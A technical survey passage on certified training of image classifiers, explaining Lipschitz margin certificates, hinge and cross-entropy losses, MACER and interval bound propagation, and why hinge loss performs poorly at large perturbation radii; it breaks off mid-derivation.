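# Hinge loss in certified training: why it fails at large perturbation radii and which margin objectives replaced it

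## Certified radius, output margin and the hinge loss

Certified training builds classifiers whose predictions come with a proof that no change to the input smaller than a stated size can alter them. It grew out of the discovery, in the early 2010s, that accurate image classifiers fail on images altered too slightly for a person to notice. Many certified classifiers derive the proof from the gap between the score of the right class and the highest score of any wrong one. Hinge loss seemed the natural objective for training them because it penalises every training sample whose gap falls short of a fixed target. It works poorly when the guarantee has to cover large changes, and since 2018 researchers have repaired it, mixed it with other losses or dropped it.

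An image classifier computes one score per class from an image's pixel values and predicts the class with the highest score. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small, deliberately chosen change to the pixel values that gives a wrong class the highest score. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. Testing a classifier with ordinary noise therefore reveals little about them.

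The *perturbation radius*, written ε, is the limit on the size of a change, and that size depends on how it is measured. The two most common measures are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest amount by which any single pixel value changes, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the change, or the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the general definitions.

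ℓ∞ and ℓ2 radii allow very different changes to an image. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows all 3,072 numbers to change by eight steps at once, a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows one number to change by 36 steps, or every number to change by about two thirds of a step, but not both.

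### Resisting attacks and having a proof

One defence is to train on perturbed images and then check that known attacks fail. Adversarial training, the best-known version, searches for the worst perturbation of each training image and trains on the result. Because the search is approximate, the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the true worst case, and the finished model has no guarantee against an attack that searches better. Such defences have a poor record. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that Athalye and colleagues found many of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, inadequate soon after the acceptances were announced.

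A certified defence replaces the search with a calculation that covers every perturbation within the radius. Brau and colleagues stress that neither robustness nor certifiability implies the other. For a linear classifier, one can always compute the exact distance to the decision boundary, but if that distance is tiny, the proof is valid and guarantees little robustness. A network trained with aggressive data augmentation may be hard to fool without there being any way to prove it.

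For common neural networks, completely checking whether a prediction can change is NP-complete, and so infeasible for networks of any interesting size. Other methods need less computation. Randomised smoothing, for example, gives a probabilistic guarantee by using many noisy copies of the input. The method relevant to hinge loss needs a single pass through the network and a known limit on the network's sensitivity.

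### The Lipschitz certificate

That limit is the *Lipschitz constant* L, an upper bound on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input, in a stated norm. A network with L = 1 is *1-Lipschitz*. Designers can build one by chaining 1-Lipschitz layers, because a network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants.

If a network is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, changing the input by at most ε in that norm changes each class score by at most ε. The *margin* is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. The true class's score can fall by at most ε, and the highest other score can rise by at most ε, even if a different class becomes the runner-up. The margin therefore falls by at most 2ε, so if it started above 2ε, it stays positive and the prediction does not change. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity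 Distance Nets*, apply this test to networks that are 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ by construction. The *certified radius*, within which the proof holds, is half the margin, or margin/(2L) for a network with Lipschitz constant L.

In ℓ2 the limit applies to the scores jointly. The list of score changes has a Euclidean length of at most L·ε, so one score can use up the whole allowance only if the others stand still. Let a be the fall in the true class's score and b the rise in its rival's:

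- the margin drops by a + b, while a² + b² can be at most (L·ε)²;
- the sum is largest when the two are equal, at a = b = L·ε/√2;
- the largest possible drop is therefore √2·L·ε.

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, an output margin above √2·L·ε proves that no perturbation of ℓ2 norm up to ε can change the prediction. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this in 2018, and Luo and colleagues reach the same factor by treating the margin as a function of the input whose Lipschitz constant is at most √2·L. The certified radius is therefore margin/(√2·L). In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) set this radius to zero when the margin is negative.

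Suppose a network that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ gives a photograph of a cat the scores cat 0.50, dog 0.42 and ship 0.10. The margin is 0.08, so the certified radius is 0.04, or about 10/255. At ε = 8/255 (0.031), the worst case lowers cat to 0.469 and raises dog to 0.451, so cat still has the highest score. At ε = 16/255 (0.063), cat could fall to 0.437 and dog could rise to 0.483, so the prediction is no longer certified. A successful attack may not exist, but the bound doesn't rule one out. If the same scores came from a network that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, the certified radius would be 0.08/√2, or about 14/255.

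Suppose instead that the photograph shows a dog. The margin is then −0.08, a *negative margin*, and the answer "cat" is as stable as it was when it was correct. The Lipschitz bound proves that a prediction will not change, whether or not it is correct.

A large margin also doesn't prove robustness without a known L. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. In a ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, the margin drops from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 around the same image. The scale of the scores is arbitrary. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) note in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction.

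Computing the Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard, and multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound that can be far too high. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that for a network trained without regard to L, this bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. When they included the bound in the training objective, the ratio fell to 1.4.

The derivation also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found pairs of inputs that refute certificates issued by a formally verified certifier. For normally trained networks, these false certificates appeared only at radii of about two millionths or less, too small to matter. Tampering with the weights of a digit classifier produced false certificates at a radius of 0.3, where at least 24 of 9,549 certified test images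 had an image within that radius that the network classified differently.

### From a count to a loss

*Certified accuracy* at radius ε is the share of samples that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. When L is known, this is the share of samples whose margin exceeds 2·L·ε in ℓ∞ or √2·L·ε in ℓ2. At ε = 0 it equals *clean accuracy*, the share of unperturbed samples classified correctly.

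Networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight, then shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This doesn't work on a count of certified samples, because each sample contributes either 1 or 0, so the gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. At ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, for example, the threshold is 0.063, and raising a margin from 0.05 to 0.06 brings the sample much closer to a certificate without changing the count. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) gives the equivalent argument for plain accuracy, which can differ by 1 between two outputs that are arbitrarily close together.

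Training therefore needs a substitute that changes gradually. Hinge loss is the simplest:

hinge loss = max(θ − margin, 0)

The *hinge threshold* θ is the margin required of every sample. Zhang and colleagues state that it should exceed 2ε for a network that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. The corresponding value in ℓ2 is √2·L·ε. The average training loss reaches zero only when every sample has a margin of at least θ, which in the ℓ∞ case gives every training sample a certified radius of at least θ/2. Much of the loss's appeal is that reaching its minimum of zero means certifying every training sample.

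When a sample's margin is below θ, each unit of margin gained lowers the hinge loss by one unit, however far below θ the margin is. Above θ, the loss is flat and the sample has no further influence. Below θ, the gradient acts on only two scores, raising that of the true class and lowering that of the highest-scoring other class. Zhang and colleagues consider this sparsity a weakness of hinge loss because it ignores what the other scores could contribute.

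Papers on two-class problems often use a single score f whose sign is the prediction. Béthune and colleagues write the hinge loss for this score as max(0, m − y·f), where the label y is +1 or −1. They call the threshold m the "margin", a common source of confusion. In this setting, the certified radius of a 1-Lipschitz network is at least |f|, with no factor of 2 or √2, because only one score can change.

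*Cross-entropy*, the usual classification loss, has no threshold margin beyond which its gradient is zero. It converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, then takes the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. For scores z and true class y, the loss is log(Σ exp(zᵢ)) − z_y. Gradient descent raises the true class's score, with a gradient of size one minus its probability, and lowers every other score, with a gradient of size equal to that class's probability. With only two classes, the loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)) and its gradient with respect to the margin has size 1/(1 + e^margin). This is close to 1 for a badly misclassified sample, 0.5 at a margin of zero and about 0.05 at a margin of 3.

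The table shows both losses at the scale of the cat example, with ε = 8/255, θ = 0.063 and the two-class form of cross-entropy. "Pull" is how fast the loss falls as the margin grows.

| Margin | Certified at 8/255 | Hinge loss | Hinge pull | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | no | 0.463 | 1 | 0.913 | 0.60 |
| −0.08 | no | 0.143 | 1 | 0.734 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | no | 0.013 | 1 | 0.668 | 0.49 |
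| 0.08 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.654 | 0.48 |

Hinge loss gives the hopeless sample at −0.40 the same gradient as the one at 0.05, which is just short of certification. Cross-entropy also gives all four samples nearly the same gradient, because its gradient fades over several units of margin and these margins are fractions of a unit. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) describes the opposite problem at large margins, where cross-entropy is small and its gradients stop enlarging the margin even if the network has spare capacity.

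Dividing the scores by a constant, the *temperature*, before computing the loss shifts the range over which the pull fades. Béthune and colleagues multiply by a constant instead, and describe cross-entropy as a differentiable proxy for the number of errors. The network that minimises cross-entropy does not necessarily make the fewest errors, but a larger multiplier brings its accuracy closer to the highest attainable on the training data.

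### What counts as a large radius

Tests usually use a few fixed radii. For CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, Zhang and colleagues mainly use 8/255 and also test 2/255 and 16/255. In ℓ2 the usual values are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, and *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) adds 255/255, or ε = 1. According to Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) in *LipNeXt*, the usual radius is 36/255 for Lipschitz-based methods and 1 for randomised smoothing. In practice, a large radius means one at the upper end of these ranges. The last column follows from the certificate.

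| Norm | ε | ε as a decimal | Margin a 1-Lipschitz network must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| ℓ∞ | 16/255 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| ℓ2 | 36/255 | 0.141 | 0.200 |
| ℓ2 | 72/255 | 0.282 | 0.399 |
| ℓ2 | 108/255 | 0.424 | 0.599 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.414 |

In principle, a classifier could be both accurate and robust at all of these ℓ∞ radii. Zhang and colleagues cite a measurement showing that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are more than 0.21 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so even at a radius of 16/255, the regions around two such images where the classifier's prediction must stay constant don't overlap.

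In practice, certified accuracy falls steeply as the radius grows. The smaller of the two networks that Hu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data classifies 81.5% of clean test images correctly. It certifies 71.2% of them at a radius of 36/255, 59.2% at 72/255 and 45.9% at 108/255. On ImageNet, which is much larger and more varied, they trained separate models for the two usual radii because the two are so far apart. Their two-billion-parameter models certify 41.2% at 36/255 and 22.4% at 1.

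The choice of radius can also reverse a ranking. In the same CIFAR-10 comparison, Prach and Lampert's AOL network has a clean accuracy of only 71.6% and trails the smaller LipNeXt network at radii of 36/255 and 72/255, but it leads at 108/255 with 49.0%.

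## Hinge losses in certified training from 2018 to 2020

Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku and colleagues published in 2018, is very close to hinge loss, though it does not use the name. The ℓ2 certificate needs a margin above √2·L·ε, so during training the method adds that amount to the score of every wrong class and then computes cross-entropy as usual. A sample with a margin of exactly √2·L·ε therefore has the same loss as a sample whose true class ties with the runner-up in ordinary training.

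Write θ for √2·L·ε. For scores z and true class y, the loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(θ + zᵢ − z_y)), summed over the wrong classes i.

Among the wrong classes, the highest-scoring one has the largest exponent, θ − margin. The 1 in the sum is an exponential with exponent zero, so the largest exponent overall is max(0, θ − margin), which is hinge loss. The loss is the logarithm of a sum of K exponentials, so it is at least as large as the largest exponent and exceeds it by at most log K, about 2.3 for ten classes. Lipschitz-margin training therefore minimises a smoothed hinge loss that puts some gradient on every wrong class, not only the highest-scoring one.

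The amount of rounding depends on the scale of the scores. With two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has size 1/(1 + e^(margin − θ)). At ε = 36/255, a network with L = 1 has θ = 0.2, and the gradient's size falls only from 0.55 at a margin of zero to 0.45 at a margin of 2θ. Multiplying all the scores by 100 raises θ to 20 without changing any certified radius. The gradient's size is then almost exactly 1 at a margin of zero and almost exactly 0 at 2θ, as in hinge loss. Later ℓ2 losses keep θ as an offset and control the rounding with a temperature.

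Tsuzuku and colleagues re-estimate L at every training step and backpropagate through the estimate, so training can lower the loss by widening margins or by reducing L. They argue that the method maximises the number of training samples with a certified radius above ε, as long as ordinary training maximises the number classified correctly. They also point out that if ε is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function. Such a function has L = 0, so the offset is zero and the loss is log K at any radius.

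They needed two adjustments to keep training stable. They raised ε linearly to its target over the first five epochs (passes through the training data), and they set each sample's offset according to its current margin. A misclassified sample gets no offset, so its loss is plain cross-entropy. A correctly classified sample with a margin between zero and θ gets an offset equal to that margin. With two classes, this keeps the size of the gradient with respect to the margin at 0.5 between zero and θ, and the gradient shrinks above θ.

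On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, a 16-layer network trained at ε = 0.01 had a clean accuracy of 96.4%. More than half of the test images had a certified radius above 0.029, nearly three times the training ε. At ε = 0.1, with some layers replaced to tighten the bound, clean accuracy fell to 86% and the median certified radius was just over 0.08. If the true median is close to that figure, most test images had a certified radius below the training ε.

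### Hinge loss on 1-Lipschitz networks

A network with a known Lipschitz constant makes θ a fixed number, which suits an ordinary hinge loss. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, built such networks and trained them with

Σ max(0, θ − (z_y − zᵢ)), summed over the wrong classes i.

This version adds up the shortfall against every wrong class. If all nine wrong classes in a ten-class problem score within θ of the true class or above it, the sample pushes the true class's score up nine times as hard as a sample with only one such class. Anil and colleagues chose this loss because they found it more effective than Lipschitz-margin training. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) also used a multi-class hinge loss in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, saying they wanted large output margins.

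The fifth column of the table gives the radius that each threshold guarantees, derived from the certificates. MNIST is a standard dataset of handwritten digits.

| Experiment | Norm | L | θ | Certified radius at θ | Radii tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues, MNIST | ℓ∞ | 1,000 | 100 or 300 | 0.05 or 0.15 | 0.1 and 0.3 (attacks) |
| Li and colleagues, MNIST | ℓ2 | 1 | 2.12 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
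| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 1 | 0.7071 | 0.50 | 0.141 (36/255) |

Researchers had no settled rule for choosing θ. Li and colleagues set it to require three and a half times the test radius on CIFAR-10 but slightly less than the test radius on MNIST, so an MNIST sample can reach zero loss and still have no certificate at the test radius of 1.58. Anil and colleagues state the ℓ∞ condition as a margin above L·ε/2, a quarter of the 2·L·ε that the worst case requires, but their error rates under attack don't depend on that formula.

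Raising the threshold θ increased the error on clean test digits but reduced the error under attack. Anil and colleagues trained a network with MaxMin in place of ReLU, the usual activation function. ReLU sets negative values to zero, while MaxMin sorts values in pairs and so passes gradients back at full size. With θ = 100, the MaxMin network misclassified 1.9% of clean digits and 44.4% under attack at radius 0.1. With θ = 300, those error rates were 5.3% and 24.4%. At radius 0.3, the error was 99.8% with θ = 100 and 77.7% with θ = 300.

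The ReLU networks did much worse at the same thresholds, with clean error of 6.2% at θ = 100 and 16.9% at θ = 300. The loss was also the same, so the difference comes from the margins each kind of network can produce. A threshold that one architecture can meet with little increase in clean error may be far too high for another.

Li and colleagues extended the gradient-preserving design to convolutional networks by building convolutions that preserve the norm of their input. Their larger network certified 58.3% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 36/255, with a clean accuracy of 72.2%. The best earlier method in their comparison, a convex relaxation method from Wong and colleagues, certified 52.0% with a clean accuracy of 61.2%. On MNIST at a radius of 1.58, the hinge-trained network classified 98.7% of the digits correctly but certified only 56.4%, so about 42% were classified correctly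 but not certified.

These results are weak evidence for hinge loss itself, though they made it look like a sound default. Li and colleagues used the same hinge loss for every kind of convolution they compared, and credited the gain to the layers. Replacing their convolutions with spectrally normalised ones, which cap each layer's amplification without preserving length, cut certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 53.6%.

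### Randomised smoothing and MACER

The fullest argument for hinge loss in this period concerned a different kind of certificate. Randomised smoothing takes any classifier f and builds a new one that returns the class f predicts most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the input. Slightly moving the input shifts the noise distribution only slightly, so the vote shares can't change abruptly. Let p₁ be the share of noisy copies that f assigns to the true class and p₂ the largest share of any other class. If p₁ exceeds p₂, the ℓ2 certified radius is

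(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Cohen and colleagues proved this formula in 2019. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.32. With 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.58. The guarantee is only probabilistic because p₁ and p₂ are estimates from a finite sample of noisy copies, and Brau and colleagues note that greater confidence costs more computation.

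Cohen and colleagues trained f with cross-entropy on noisy images, which does not directly maximise the certified radius. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) was designed to maximise it. It split the certified error into two parts, each with its own loss: samples that the smoothed classifier gets wrong, and samples that it gets right but with too small a radius. Each loss had to be an upper bound on the error it replaced, have usable gradients and be numerically stable.

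The radius formula fails the second requirement as it stands, because vote shares estimated by counting have no useful gradient. Zhai and colleagues replaced each vote with the network's class probabilities and averaged these over the noisy copies. The smoothed classifier built from these averages has a certificate of the same form.

Stability was the harder problem, because the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as the probability approaches 0 or 1. The slope is 2.5 at a probability of 0.5, 5.7 at 0.9, 37 at 0.99 and about 300 at 0.999. If training simply maximised the radius, the samples that were already the safest would produce very large gradients and outweigh the rest.

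Zhai and colleagues therefore put the radius inside a hinge. Write ξ for Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂), which plays the part of the margin. Their robustness loss is

(λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0), for correctly classified samples only,

where γ is the hinge threshold and λ sets the weight of the term. Cross-entropy applies to every sample alongside it. Only correct samples with a radius below σγ/2 contribute to the robustness term.

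Their Proposition 1 states that the gradients are then bounded. A short argument shows why:

- p₂ can be at most 1 − p₁, so ξ is at least 2·Φ⁻¹(p₁);
- if ξ is below γ, Φ⁻¹(p₁) is below γ/2, which keeps p₁ away from 1;
- p₂ is the largest of the other shares, so it is at least (1 − p₁) divided by their number, which keeps it away from 0;
- the sample is correctly classified, so p₁ is the largest share of all and can't approach 0 either.

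Zhai and colleagues used γ = 8, which bounds the slope with respect to p₁ but still lets it reach about 7,500. That setting also puts the cap at a radius of 4σ, or 1.0 for σ = 0.25, where their models certified no test images. The hinge in MACER thus removes extreme gradients but still pushes almost every correctly classified sample toward a larger radius. When Zhai and colleagues lowered γ, certified accuracy at large radii fell.

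The combined loss jumps when a misclassified sample becomes correctly classified. With λ = 12, σ = 0.25 and γ = 8, the robustness term rises from 0 to 12 at that point. Gradient descent is unaffected because the gradient on either side does not include the jump. The cross-entropy term moves the sample across the decision boundary, and the hinge term then starts to increase the sample's certified radius.

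Zhai and colleagues compared MACER on CIFAR-10 with Cohen and colleagues' cross-entropy training and with Salman and colleagues' method, which trains the smoothed classifier on adversarial perturbations. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at selected ℓ2 radii. Misclassified images count as zero in the average radius.

| σ | Training | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.75 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
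| 0.25 | Cross-entropy | 75 | 60 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0.416 |
| 0.25 | Adversarial | 74 | 67 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0.538 |
| 0.25 | MACER | 81 | 71 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0.556 |
| 0.50 | Cross-entropy | 65 | 54 | 32 | 23 | 4 | 0.491 |
| 0.50 | Adversarial | 50 | 46 | 40 | 38 | 23 | 0.709 |
| 0.50 | MACER | 66 | 60 | 46 | 38 | 12 | 0.726 |

MACER beats plain cross-entropy at every radius where either certifies anything. It is more accurate than adversarial training at small radii but less accurate at large ones. At σ = 0.50, it is 16 points ahead of adversarial training on clean images, level at a radius of 1 and 11 points behind at 1.75. At σ = 1, the two methods are within a point of each other at every radius. The pattern also appears on ImageNet at σ = 1, where MACER scores 48% against adversarial training's 40% on clean images, but 14% against 20% at a radius of 3.

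Zhai and colleagues base their claim that MACER performs better mainly on the average radius, where it leads in every setting, though sometimes narrowly. Gains at small radii can offset losses at large ones in this average, so someone who needs a guarantee at one large radius would choose a different method from the same table. MACER also trained faster, taking 118 hours on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, compared with 193 for adversarial training. Raising λ improved results at large radii but lowered clean accuracy.

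### What happens to misclassified samples

Anil et al. and Li et al. apply the hinge loss's full gradient to misclassified samples, however negative the margin. MACER uses only cross-entropy on those samples, since they have no certified radius to enlarge. Like MACER's hinge term, the clipped hinge loss of 2021 has no gradient on them.

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) had already split the loss this way in a defence without certificates. It measures each sample's distance to the decision boundary in input space, applies a capped hinge to that distance for correctly classified samples, and uses cross-entropy for misclassified ones. An attack estimates the distance by searching for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction, so the distance does not certify robustness.

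Ding and colleagues also had trouble with the output margin. They show that improving the margin at the point where the attack succeeds can push the boundary away from a sample. In practice, the gradients were unstable because they jump whenever a different wrong class becomes the highest-scoring, and they don't depend on the scores of the other wrong classes. The finished method therefore uses cross-entropy at that point as well. It uses the hinge only to select which correctly classified samples to train on, namely those still closer to the boundary than the cap.

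### Raising the radius gradually

Interval bound propagation, which certifies ordinary networks without a Lipschitz constant, raised further doubt about hinge loss. The method starts with the range of values that each pixel can take within an ℓ∞ radius of ε and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value. At the output, it compares the lowest score in the true class's range with the highest score in every other class's range. If the true class's score is still the highest, no perturbation within the radius can change the prediction.

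Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained on these worst-case scores. They compared cross-entropy with a hinge loss and a smoothed hinge, each applied to the worst-case gap for every wrong class, and cross-entropy gave higher certified accuracy on all their datasets and model sizes. Work on 1-Lipschitz networks had mostly lacked such a direct comparison of losses. The result may not carry over to Lipschitz certificates, where ε enters through a fixed threshold, because in interval training ε changes the scores themselves and the network has to learn to keep its own bounds tight.

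Gowal and colleagues also found it necessary to start training at ε = 0 and raise it slowly to the target radius. Over the same training run, they shifted the objective from the ordinary loss alone to an equal weighting of the ordinary and worst-case losses. In a small example of theirs, the intervals are very loose at first and tighten as training proceeds, which suggests one reason why training at the target radius from the start fails. At a large ε, an untrained network would have very poor worst-case scores on nearly every sample.

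*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports that the increase in ε took 150 epochs on CIFAR-10. Even so, one run at a radius of 4/255 certified no test images for more than 100 epochs, although its error on clean test images soon fell to 0.2. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, the original method did not converge when ε was raised two and a half times faster. Adding a term to the loss restored convergence.

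The five-epoch increase in Lipschitz-margin training addressed a milder form of the same problem. Neither method used a plain hinge loss, so the difficulty with large radii was not limited to hinge loss. A gradual schedule can help a network reach margins within its capacity, but it does not change the final objective, so every sample is still subject to the full margin requirement once ε reaches its target.

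## The failure found in 2021: few training samples reach the required margin

The ℓ∞-distance net is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ whatever its weights are, so it should have suited hinge loss well. Zhang, Cai and colleagues introduced the design in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) and trained it on hinge loss alone, without adversarial examples or raising ε in stages. In a follow-up the same year, Zhang and a partly overlapping team found that only 1.62% of CIFAR-10 training samples finished with a margin above the threshold θ.

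### Neurons that measure distance

An ordinary neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and applies an activation function. A neuron in an ℓ∞-distance net computes

u(x) = max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b,

which is the largest gap between any input and its matching weight, plus a constant. With inputs 0.2 and 0.9, weights 0.3 and 0.5, and b = 0, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.4 and the output is 0.4. A small output means that the input resembles the weights. Taking a maximum is already non-linear, so the neuron needs no activation function.

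If each input changes by at most ε, each gap changes by at most ε, and so does the largest gap. Each layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, and so is any stack of such layers. This design avoids the slow projection step that Anil and colleagues' earlier network needed to keep its weight matrices within a limit. The last layer has one neuron per class and supplies the class scores. In the original version, the sign of these scores is reversed so that a closer match scores higher. The CIFAR-10 network had six layers, with 5,120 neurons in each hidden layer.

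Zhang, Cai and colleagues chose hinge loss because of a theorem about two-class problems. The theorem bounds the test error under perturbations of size r by the share of training samples with a margin of at most r + δ, plus terms that include the size of the network. They concluded that a large margin on the training data would be enough. For this network and 50,000 training images, the size term is roughly 700,000 before constants. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. The bound also depends on the share of samples below a margin threshold, which is not the quantity that hinge loss ended up minimising.

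The trained network classified 56.80% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and certified 33.30% at a radius of 8/255. Interval bound propagation had certified 29.19%. The best earlier method had certified 33.38%, but its clean accuracy was only 46.29%. Adding a small conventional network on top of the distance layers and training the combined network with interval bounds raised certified accuracy to 35.42% but cut clean accuracy to 50.80%.

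Other methods have since achieved better results in ℓ∞. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes the best results to ReLU networks trained on a mixture of adversarial outputs and worst-case bounds, and describes Lipschitz certificates as most effective in ℓ2.

### Sparse gradients and the ℓp-relaxation

Taking the maximum makes the neuron easy to certify but hard to train. In the small example above, slightly changing the first weight does not affect the output, because the second gap is larger. In a neuron with 5,120 inputs, usually only one weight has a non-zero gradient for a given image. When Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained the network directly from random weights, fewer than 1% of its parameters changed in an epoch.

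Their remedy, the *ℓp-relaxation*, replaces the maximum during training with the ℓp distance,

(Σ |xᵢ − wᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

which approaches the largest gap as p grows. For finite p, every weight with a non-zero gap has some gradient. Its size, relative to that of the weight with the largest gap, is the ratio of the two gaps raised to the power p − 1. At p = 8, a weight whose gap is 90% of the largest still gets 48% of the largest gradient. At p = 1,000, even a weight at 99% of the largest gap gets only about 0.004%.

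On CIFAR-10, they held p at 8 for 100 epochs, raised it exponentially to 1,000 over the next 650, and trained for the last 50 with the exact maximum. Without this relaxation and two smaller training aids, the network certified 7.02% of test images and classified only 28.21% correctly. The relaxation alone raised certified accuracy to 32.56%, and the two aids, a special initialisation and a matching form of weight decay, added another 0.74 points.

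Because of the relaxation, the network also changes during training even when its weights don't. Zhang and colleagues found that the optimiser, Adam, had to discount old gradients faster than its default, because gradients computed at a lower p become misleading. They also had to shrink a small constant in Adam's update rule that would otherwise have outweighed the tiny gradients at high p.

### What the 1.62% means

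The count used the original settings, with θ = 80/255 for a test radius of 8/255. Of the 50,000 training images, about 810 finished with a margin above θ and therefore zero loss. Zhang and colleagues then trained for 4,000 epochs, five times as long, and the share of such images stayed below 2.5%, so too little training time is unlikely to be the explanation.

A margin above θ is a much stricter requirement than a certificate. At a radius of 8/255, the certificate needs a margin above 16/255, while θ = 80/255 corresponds to a certified radius of 40/255. An image with a margin of 20/255 is therefore certified but still incurs a loss of 60/255. The 1.62% figure shows how rarely the flat part of the loss applied, not how many training images were certified.

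Zero loss was also impossible, because some CIFAR-10 images of different classes are too close together. Li, Xin and Zhang (2021), in *Boosting Certified ℓ∞ Robustness with EMA Method and Ensemble Model*, give the smallest distance as 54/255, or about 0.21. Each class score of a 1-Lipschitz network can change by at most 54/255 between the two closest images. Their margins can therefore add up to at most 108/255, so they cannot both reach 80/255. This limit applies only to images less than 80/255 from an image of another class, and it does not explain why so few of the others reached θ.

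### A network that certifies every training image

Zhang and colleagues showed that a large enough network of distance neurons can represent a robust classifier of photographs, so limited expressive power does not explain the failure in networks of that size. By their Theorem 3.2, if differently labelled samples in a set of n are at least 2r apart in ℓ∞, some two-layer ℓ∞-distance net with n hidden neurons certifies every sample at radius r. For CIFAR-10, 2r is 54/255, so r is 27/255, more than three times the usual test radius.

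The proof builds a nearest-neighbour classifier:

- Each hidden neuron uses one training image as its weights, so its output is the distance from the input to that image.
- The output neuron for class j has a large weight C for every hidden neuron whose image belongs to class j, a weight of 0 for the others, and b = −C.
- For an image of class j at distance d, the gap is C − d. For any other image, the gap is simply d. Because C is at least twice any distance in the dataset, the largest gap always belongs to the closest image of class j.
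- Subtracting C leaves minus the distance to that image, which is the score of class j.

Suppose C = 4 and the training set has two cats and a dog. The input is the first cat, which is 0.3 from the other cat and 0.25 from the dog. The gaps at the cat neuron are 4, 3.7 and 0.25, so its score is 4 − 4 = 0. The gaps at the dog neuron are 0, 0.3 and 3.75, so its score is 3.75 − 4 = −0.25. The margin is therefore 0.25, the distance to the nearest image of another class. In general, a training image's own class scores 0 and every other class scores −2r or less, so the margin is at least 2r.

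The theorem provides only limited evidence about the trained network. For CIFAR-10, the construction needs 50,000 hidden neurons, but the trained network had 25,600 across its five hidden layers. A version of the proof for deeper networks allows up to 16,154 neurons per hidden layer at six layers, about three times the trained network's width. The constructed network also memorises its training set, and the theorem gives no guarantee for new photographs.

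Zhang, Jiang and colleagues later explained why the choice of neuron matters so much in ℓ∞, in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022). They studied 1-Lipschitz networks built from ordinary weighted sums and activation functions. For logical functions as simple as AND and OR on d inputs, they constructed datasets on which no such network can certify a radius above 1/(2d), although some 1-Lipschitz classifier certifies 1/2. With 100 inputs, these radii are 0.005 and 0.5. A two-layer ℓ∞-distance net can represent every Boolean function.

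Zhang and colleagues replaced the loss and certified 40.06% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 with the same architecture. This is the most direct evidence that the network had unused capacity.

### How hinge loss becomes an average

Let q be the share of samples with a margin of at least θ. Only the other samples contribute to hinge loss, so its average is

(1 − q) · (θ − average margin of the samples below θ).

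When q is 1.62%, this is very close to

θ − average margin of all samples.

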